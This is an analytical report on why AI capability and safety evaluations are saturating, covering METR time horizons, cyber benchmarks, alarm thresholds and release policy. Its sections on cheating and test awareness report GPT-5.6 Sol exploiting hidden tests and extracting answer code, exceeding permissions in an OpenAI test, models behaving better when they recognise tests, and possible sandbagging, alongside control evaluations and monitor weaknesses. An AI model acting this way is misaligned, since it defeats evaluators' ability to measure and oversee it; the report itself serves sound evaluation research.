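Saturation is easy to see on an ordinary benchmark because scores bunch up near the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score higher without cheating, and AI companies have stopped reporting the scores.

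A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation appears as uncertainty instead. Tasks far from the length at which METR's fitted curve crosses 50% add little. If a model has a probability *p* of completing a task, one run on it adds information about the curve's position in proportion to

*p*(1 − *p*)

The information a run gives about a model's ability is proportional to the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. That product is 0.25 for a task the model completes half the time and about 0.02 for one it completes 98% of the time, so roughly 13 runs on the easy task give as much information as one on the harder task. Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, 82 take people less than four minutes, and strong models nearly always pass those.

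Only tasks that a model fails can put an upper limit on its time horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed very few. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that should take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. According to METR (2026), its error bars used to be about a factor of two in each direction. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end was still close to a factor of two from the estimate, but the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate. METR's Joel Becker, who remembered the result as 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to eight or 20.

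METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* quotes METR as saying that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, which made measurements in that range "unstable". Even if a model passed all five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be as low as 55%, since a model with that rate would pass all five about 5% of the time.

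The narrower interval for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6 is not evidence that METR measured the newer model better, because METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its existing tasks and refitting the curve. This cannot show how the model would have done on a 50-hour task that the suite lacks. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, but METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the separate intervals suggest, because models' results on the tasks are correlated.

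Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people further widens the intervals, but only by 14% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The shortage of hard tasks seems to be a bigger problem for the strongest models.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 study, shows how much a lack of hard tasks can affect an estimate of a model's ability. It measured the length of task Astra could do when it had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. The researchers estimated a horizon of 2.5 hours from the 31 benchmarks with short answers. When they added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question on them, the estimate fell to 19 minutes.

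The assumption is plausible because Astra did badly on some much shorter puzzles, but it is still a guess used in place of missing evidence. When the researchers used one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the estimate was usually above an hour. They settled on a range of eight minutes to one hour and said that reliable measurements would need longer tasks.

*How to game the METR plot* had raised a similar objection to METR's original suite. It argued that only 14 tasks had shaped much of the debate about AI progress in 2025, and that because the tasks' topics were public, a developer could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

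### Why harder tests arrive late

METR's January revision added longer tasks, which is the obvious solution, but it was a limited step. METR says these tasks came from an existing collection and had passed its quality checks since the first paper. In its report on the winter's work, METR already described the new suite as "nearly saturated".

Brand-new tasks take much longer to prepare because METR has to time people attempting them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Nguyen and Fithian say that METR typically gets about four attempts per task, which would bring the cost to $32,000. METR can afford that for some tasks, but experienced programmers might have to leave their jobs for a month to take part. METR staff say that collecting human times for the existing tasks took several researcher-years, and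 the set is still incomplete.

Longer tasks also go out of date quickly. If METR extended its reliable range from 16 hours to 160, the extension would cover about 3.3 doublings of models' time horizons, so how much longer the suite stayed useful would depend on how fast those horizons grow.

| Doubling time | Extra life from tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | About 21 months |
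| 131 days (models since 2023) | About 14 months |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | About 10 months |

Lee expected such an extension to last at least a couple of years, which roughly fits the slowest of these rates. At the faster rates, METR would need to start the next set of tasks almost as soon as it finished this one.

A test suite can become outdated before it is finished. METR worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks in which a model has to recreate existing software. METR staff said that MirrorCode was less representative of the work in METR's main suite than they wanted, and that models seemed to have partly saturated it during development. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks.

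The time a human needs is also a less clear measure of difficulty for very long tasks. Cotra says that a team can usually divide a month-long software project into pieces, whereas one person has to debug a single fault from start to finish. If a model can do each piece and keep good records, it may find the month-long project little harder than a week-long one. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a project well is difficult. METR adds that most human projects lasting months involve collaboration, while its own tasks are self-contained.

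METR's November update, with its longer and more open-ended tasks, came more than six months after the warning about 16 hours. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change but thought researchers still had much more to do. METR staff are also looking for measures that do not depend on timing people, such as having AI models estimate a task's difficulty.

Models can also outgrow a test when people become unwilling to work without them. METR has compared how fast software developers work with and without AI. It found that early 2025 models slowed experienced developers down, and a follow-up trial suggested that newer models speed them up. But METR now considers the method unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or held back work that they expected AI to speed up, so the true speedup was probably larger than the data showed. Studies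 that time people on long tasks may face the same difficulty if professionals no longer want to spend weeks programming without AI.

### How cyber tests changed

By the last quarter of 2025, the security company Armadin had concluded that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated", its co-founder David Slater said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (summer 2026). He said that Armadin's AI agents, helped by extra training and human experts, had surpassed every public benchmark within four weeks.

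Armadin sells AI-run security testing, so it benefits from such a claim, and extra training can raise a benchmark score more than real skill. Other evidence supports the claim, though. Mythos Preview exhausted AISI's longest cyber tasks, and Epoch AI found benchmarks on which both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored near the maximum.

The tests replacing staged puzzles and known flaws measure whether a model can achieve an attacker's goals. In late June 2026, Irregular released a benchmark that tests whether a model can run commands on a remote machine, gain higher access rights and reach a restricted network. The security company Wiz and the benchmarking firm Vals AI have been developing similar tests. Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard jailbreak benchmark that would measure how much harm a jailbreak allows, not just whether one is possible.

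American government agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but outsiders also cannot tell when models have outgrown the tests.

More realistic tests can saturate quickly too. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed attempt on AISI's Zero Energy network, so the success rate could not separate them. Their costs did differ, with GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solution less than half of GPT-6 Astra's. Slater wants new benchmarks to record the effort and cost of an attack, and the Zero Energy results support doing so. A model that can already complete an attack every time can still become cheaper and faster, which would matter to an attacker with a limited budget.

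### When a model cheats

METR defines cheating, also called reward hacking, as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples in its own tests. Reinforcement learning is a likely cause, since it rewards whatever passes the check, including shortcuts. Developers can use almost any automatically graded task for such training. METR says that test designers who want to avoid overestimating models therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

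GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in METR's June 2026 evaluation. In one task, it used its interim submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted such runs.

The decision about how to score cheating makes the highest of these figures about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At METR's recent doubling times of 89 and 131 days, that equals 13 to 20 months of progress.

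Each way of counting can mislead:

- Counting cheating as failure denies the model credit for work it did not do, but a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to finish the task honestly.
- Dropping the runs sounds neutral, but it left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.
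- Counting cheating as success rewards the wrong ability. Finding a hidden answer may take real skill, but it is not the skill the task was meant to measure. The resulting figure is also far beyond the length of any task in the suite.

METR endorsed none of the three figures because the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Even the strictest figure can be too high, because an undetected cheating run still counts as a success. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have got different figures. Clearer instructions might have helped, but would have made the result harder to compare with those for older models.

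METR instead used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

That conclusion needed only a rough estimate, so it could hold even though the main test had failed. Later evidence also supports it, since GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on Epoch AI's October test of automated research.

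After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test for a related problem, which is whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement on one kind of misbehaviour, but it does not show that Astra never cheats in other ways, or that it would behave as well if it did not recognise the test.

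### When a model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In early 2026, METR wrote that AI systems typically know when they are being tested, and that they can choose to behave better and do so. A few months later, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its own situation. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits how far its alignment results apply outside the tests.

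Making a test resemble ordinary work can reduce the problem. OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, a much smaller improvement than the fall from 48% to 0% on the purpose-built test. Evaluation awareness could explain some of the difference, but the two tests also count different kinds of behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show whether it does.

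These results concern propensity. For capability scores, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A model that sandbagged on a test of biological or cyber skills could score below a capability threshold and so avoid stronger precautions, and its failure would look like an ordinary lack of ability. A model that recognised a test could also raise its score by working out what the grader would check and aiming for that instead of doing the task.

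METR's observations are good evidence that models recognise tests and sometimes behave better in them, but the evidence that released models deliberately fail dangerous-capability tests is much weaker. METR says capable models "may" hold back, and it has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch them. But it documented the opposite problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke the rules to get a higher score, as one would expect from training that rewards success. This is only limited reassurance that models don't deliberately underperform, because testers would find successful underperformance much harder to notice than clumsy cheating.

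Testers can estimate how often a model recognises a test by looking for remarks about it in the model's written reasoning. This gives a minimum rate, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The study of Astra's answers without written reasoning adds to this concern, because if Astra can do tasks that way that take people 15 to 40 minutes, it can probably recognise an artificial test that way too. A lower rate for a new model could mean that it recognises tests less often, that it mentions doing so less often, or that the tests have become more realistic.

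To get better evidence, METR is considering building highly realistic simulations, though it does not know whether this is feasible. It is also exploring tools that examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is thinking about being tested. Another possibility is for companies to track and investigate worrying behaviour in real use.

AI monitors seem to be getting better at spotting underperformance. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a benchmark of 132 examples that tests this. Without written reasoning, and at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, Astra caught 73% of the cases and GPT-5.5 caught 18%. At that rate, 1,000 honest runs would produce about 15 false alarms for people to check, which is manageable. However, a model that underperformed unprompted might behave differently from the benchmark examples.

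Testers can also look for inconsistent results, such as a model failing a task much easier than others it has passed. Such results are a reason to investigate, not proof, because newer models normally do worse than their predecessors on some tasks.

### Is a saturated test still useful as an alarm?

A saturated test cannot measure a model precisely, but a high score can still show that a dangerous capability may be present. Similarly, METR could not give an exact time horizon for Mythos Preview, but said its suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. On this view, a company can add safeguards without knowing exactly how far above a threshold its model is.

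This is enough when the threshold is within the range the test can measure and the company has already decided how to respond. Suppose a company requires stronger precautions once a model's time horizon reaches eight hours. The interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so the company should apply them, and it matters little whether the true figure is 16 hours or 50. If the threshold were 40 hours, the same result would not show whether the model had reached it.

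An alarm is also useful only if harmless models usually do not set it off. Suppose that evaluators think a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, and that any model with the capability would pass the test. If 20% of models without the capability would also pass, then a pass raises the probability to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 36%

If 90% of models without the capability would pass, the same calculation gives about 11%, so the evaluators learn almost nothing from a pass. Many biology question sets may now be nearly this uninformative, because models outscore experts on them whether or not those models could help a novice in a laboratory.

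Once a test is saturated, meaning that every recent model passes it, it cannot show whether the next model is more dangerous. A company that applied strong safeguards to one model because of such a test still needs to know whether the successor needs stronger ones. It also needs a more precise measurement before it relaxes a precaution, since the saturated test cannot show that any of these models is safe. Cheating can also produce a false warning, and a model that deliberately underperforms can hide a dangerous capability.

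Old tests remain useful for weaker models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been several months behind the closed ones in cyber ability, so a test that Astra always passes can still show when one of them reaches the level Mythos Preview had in April.

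## Testing earlier and allowing for the delay

A test result can go out of date even if the model itself doesn't change, because people write better scaffolds for it and give it more computing power after release. People also train the model further, and developers sometimes change a model without changing its name.

### What a model can gain after testing

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how large these gains can be.

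| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| More computing power during use | Raising AISI's token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14 |
| A different scaffold | Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on harder assistant tasks varied by 14 to 28 points, but METR found no significant gain for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 from their developers' own coding products |
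| A second model that picks the best reply | Llama 3.1 8B moved people's opinions by about 9 points instead of 6 |
| An update under the same name | The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than an earlier version |

Computing power made the biggest difference. A sevenfold rise in time horizon is 2.8 doublings. At AISI's estimated rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, new models would take about 13 months to improve that much, but a tester who paid for 50 million tokens would have seen the longer horizon on the first day. Test results become outdated in this way only when users can afford more computing power than the testers tried, so testers can guard against it by spending more than attackers are likely to spend today.

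Barnett and Thiergart thought future models might rely less on scaffolds because developers would train them to act as agents, though they were very unsure. METR's finding fits their guess. The effect of fine-tuning is harder to isolate because companies such as Armadin combine it with other improvements.

Updates should be the easiest change to handle, because the developer knows when it updates a model and can rerun the tests. Outsiders may not know that the model has changed. Someone who relied on the earlier GPT-4o result in March 2025 would have underestimated the model's persuasiveness by nearly a third.

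### Testing during training

If a developer tests saved copies of a model during training, it can get results before anyone depends on the finished version. To do this, it needs tests that take days rather than months, and it has to decide in advance what it will change if the results are bad.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI wants this documentation to become full safety cases, but it calls that an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

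*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post (annawang, 2026), suggests a simpler rule for internal use. A developer would file a "hash", a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days afterwards, staff could use that copy only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents or very long tasks, take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named copy early.

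The rule would let the developer keep training during the wait. If training had to stop, annawang argues, developers would save fewer copies for testing, and improvements in method would accumulate and then arrive in one larger jump. These are good reasons, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a powerful misaligned model could itself lead to a loss of control, and a wait before internal use would not prevent that.

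The length of the wait is also hard to set. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, so a 10-day wait would leave little time to fix any problems. With a 90-day wait and a time horizon that doubles every 109 days, the newest copy would have about 1.8 times the time horizon of the best one staff could use. That would be a real disadvantage for a company that relies on its models for research.

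Early copies can also mislead testers, because the finished model may be much stronger, as Claude Mythos Preview was. A reassuring result from an early copy therefore does not show that the finished model lacks dangerous capabilities, though a worrying result is still a good reason to act.

### Simpler skills as a warning

Testers can look for precursors, simpler skills that a model should acquire before a dangerous one. A model that cannot rent a server, for example, probably cannot keep copies of itself running on computers around the world. The first frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied on a "safety buffer" between the appearance of a precursor and that of the dangerous skill.

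Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways the buffer can fail. The gap between the simple skill and the dangerous one may be so small that a model acquires both between two scheduled tests. Or one underlying improvement may produce both skills at once, leaving no warning period however often the developer tests. They add that a model that narrowly fails at every part of a task might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

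Mythos Preview partly fits the second case, because general progress in coding and reasoning could improve basic and advanced hacking together. Still, AISI had seen cyber time horizons lengthen for more than a year, which gave some warning.

### Setting the alarm below the danger level

A company can also set an alert threshold below the dangerous level on the same scale, as Google DeepMind does. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a model that crossed the early-warning alert for a threshold called Cyber Uplift Level 1 but did not reach the threshold itself, which left the company time to prepare.

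The right distance depends on how fast models improve and how slowly the company reacts. Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of *H* hours, the best models' horizon doubles every *D* months, and testing a model and putting precautions in place takes *L* months. The alarm should then be at

*A* = *H* × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

For a danger level of 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months (METR's estimate of 109 days) and a delay of two months, this gives

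40 × 2^(−2/3.6) ≈ 27 hours

With METR's other recent doubling times of 89 and 131 days, the alarm would be set at 25 and 29 hours respectively, so the exact trend matters little over two months.

Uncertainty in the measurement matters much more. METR's error bars used to be about a factor of two in each direction, so a model measured at 27 hours might have been at 54, well past the danger level. To cover that possibility, the company has to halve the alarm level to about 14 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of the interval was 5.5 times the estimate, which would lower the alarm level to about 5 hours. The best models had already reached that level in January 2026, so every new frontier model would set off the alarm, and it could not be used to distinguish between them.

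Covering the whole 95% interval is cautious, because it leaves about a 2.5% chance that the true value is above the top of the interval. If the company accepts a 10% chance instead, and the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the factor of two shrinks to about 1.6 and the alarm rises to 17 hours.

The company must also allow for the time between tests, because a model could pass the alarm level the day after a test. To be safe, the company should add the whole interval to *L*.

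| Time between tests | Alarm if the measurement is exact | Alarm if the true value may be double |
|---|---|---|
| None (continuous testing) | 27 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 month | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 3 months | 15 hours | 8 hours |
| 6 months | 9 hours | 4 hours |

A company that tests every six months therefore has to take precautions far earlier than one that tests continuously, and it will more often take them for models that turn out to be harmless. Better measurement and quicker testing so have commercial value. Narrowing the error from a factor of 5.5 to two would let the company postpone costly precautions by about five months of progress.

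The formula assumes steady improvement, but Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. To allow for a similar jump in time horizon, the company would have to add seven months to its two-month delay, which would lower the alarm threshold from 27 hours to 7.

### Forecasts, schedules and automatic tests

A developer can use a reliable trend to start preparing before any model's test results raise concern. But recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast capabilities would improve, including AISI's first estimate for cyber tasks and Cotra's for METR's time horizon. It is therefore safer to use forecasts to decide when to test than to use them in place of testing. The Frontier Model Forum hopes that measurements taken during training, together with better automated tests, could identify worrying models before a developer pays for a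 full assessment.

Re-testing on a schedule can catch the gains that users find after release. Testers need continued access to the old version and enough staff to test it alongside new ones. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment by evaluators embedded in companies, with detailed reports at least every quarter. But events can interrupt a schedule, as they did when AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about eight weeks. Fixed dates are also unrelated to the changes that make a result outdated. It would probably be more useful to re-test after an update, a large fall in running costs or a new technique for drawing out abilities, with scheduled tests as a backstop.

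Automated suites are the quickest remedy because nobody has to design a new study for each model. The testing company Gray Swan runs its own benchmarks on every new release, publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. By early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

| Model | Help with chemical weapons | Help with biological weapons | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
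|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The weapons columns give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past the model's safeguards. Repeated attempts raise an attacker's odds. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance per attempt would give an even chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts. The last column gives the share of runs in which the model cheated.

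These benchmarks measure safeguards and behaviour, so a model with a low score could still be very capable of helping someone make a weapon if they got around its safeguards. Automation also works best when software can judge the result, so it can't replace a laboratory trial. Gray Swan keeps its attacks current through public contests. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% succeeded.

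### A mathematical model of the delay

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a simple theory of how testing falls behind. They place all dangers on a single scale and arrange tests along it by the level of danger each can detect. Testers estimate a model's level as the highest at which any test finds something. Tests above the model's true level never find anything, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

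The sensitivity of the tests, *k*, measures how good they are at detecting danger at each level. If *k* is the same everywhere, the chance that testers still have not noticed a crossing when the model is *d* levels past the threshold is

e^(−*kd*)

In the paper's main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. The figures fit a sensitivity of 0.5 for a weak set of tests and 2 for a strong one. The weak set has about an 8% chance of never detecting the crossing, since e^(−0.5 × 5) ≈ 0.08. When it detects the crossing, it does so 1.5 steps late on average, compared with 0.5 for the strong set.

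Gaps in the tests matter more. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests, the weak set's chance of missing the crossing rises to 40%. The strong set's chance rises to only about 10%, because its good tests just past the threshold catch most crossings.

Faster progress makes a given delay more dangerous. Suppose testers can add 0.5 of sensitivity each month and danger rises by one level a month. Then *k* is 0.5. If we ignore the scale's upper end, they detect a crossing after two months on average, when the model is two levels past the threshold. If danger rises by two levels a month, they spread the same work over twice as many levels, and *k* falls to 0.25. They still detect the crossing after two months on average, but by then the model is four levels past the threshold.

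Bova and colleagues expect testing effort to shrink because companies in a race put their money into capabilities. In their simulation, generous early funding keeps the estimate of danger accurate for a while, but the estimate abruptly falls behind near the threshold. A good record could therefore create false confidence just before the tests stop working. The researchers recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier, which track progress, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit the delay in noticing that a model has crossed the threshold.

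The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They considered evaluations by METR and Apollo Research but could not convert the results into values of *k*. The theory assumes no false alarms and leaves out the time a company needs to respond. It also treats misses at different levels as independent, but a poor scaffold or a deliberately underperforming model could make every test miss at once. The chance of missing a crossing would then be higher than the formula gives.

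### From inability to safeguards

For several years, developers could justify a release by arguing that the model could not do serious harm. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards could stop a capable model from doing harm.

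| Area | What happened to the inability argument |
|---|---|
| Biology | It failed during 2025, when OpenAI began to treat models as High because it could not rule out meaningful help for novices |
| Cyber-offence | It failed in 2026, when OpenAI classified a model as High in February and another as Critical in September |
| AI research | It weakened. METR still relied on it for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but later thought Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold |
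| Self-replication | Tests in 2025 supported it, but later models' success at breaking into networks has weakened it |
| Persuasion | Google DeepMind still used it in February 2026, though models were more persuasive than human experts in text conversations by that spring |

Shlegeris was right about biology, nearly right about cyber-offence and too early about the rest. There is too little separate public evidence to judge the claim for chemical and nuclear weapons. The argument's failure also doesn't prove that the models are dangerous. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes recent models as having crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI applied its biological classification as a precaution.

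An argument that safeguards make a model safe needs separate tests. Some measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests. In control evaluations, which Redwood Research develops, testers assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards. People act as the model's accomplices and devise strategies for it, and the testers check whether it can carry them out. Shlegeris compares this to a bank that expects a few dishonest tellers and arranges its security so that they cannot easily steal.

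Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready for this change. It is better prepared now, and AISI's experts have found biological safeguards much harder to get past. But METR's staff found new weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, so the safeguards are still far from reliable.

The argument from safeguards is also more fragile than the argument from inability. A model that really lacks an ability can't provide it to someone who steals the model either, unless someone trains it further. Safeguards protect people only while the developer controls the model, and a single new jailbreak can quickly invalidate a good test result. A developer's safeguards also have no effect on other developers' open-weight models, which AISI found to be four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability. Developers still need capability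 tests, because they can't judge how strong the safeguards should be without knowing what the model can do.

### Should releases wait for the tests?

The leaders of the largest AI companies have said that progress should slow down. White's article for the privacy association IAPP, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards and governance. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) includes OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who agree.

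Others want rules, including the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of powers to halt deployment among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a company and a public body disagree about a model's safety.

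Anthropic has also made the main argument against one company waiting alone, which is that the least careful developers would then set the pace. This is consistent with Amodei's call for all the companies to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, likewise describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Trump administration has so far avoided formally requiring companies to wait. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces are still pushing for acceleration.

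There are also practical objections to requiring every test to finish before release. Four frontier models came out while Active Site's laboratory trial was running, so such a rule could delay a model until it was no longer at the frontier. A delay also keeps a useful model from defenders, though a limited release like that of Mythos Preview reduces this problem. And if open-weight developers do not wait, slower releases by the leading companies may protect the public for only a few months.

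These objections are much weaker against a short, fixed wait for a defined set of tests. If all developers had to wait two or three weeks before releasing a significantly more capable model, none would lose ground to a rival, and outside testers could finish a basic evaluation. Slower studies could continue after release. Companies have not clearly moved toward such a wait since September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and AISI's Zero Energy results for the newer model came out two weeks after its release.

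On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent. AISI says rapid progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development. It proposes to work with developers and its American counterpart, CAISSI, on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it is not seeking to impose requirements. This voluntary approach helps preserve the goodwill on which AISI's access to models depends, but it also leaves companies free not to wait for AISI's results, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access.
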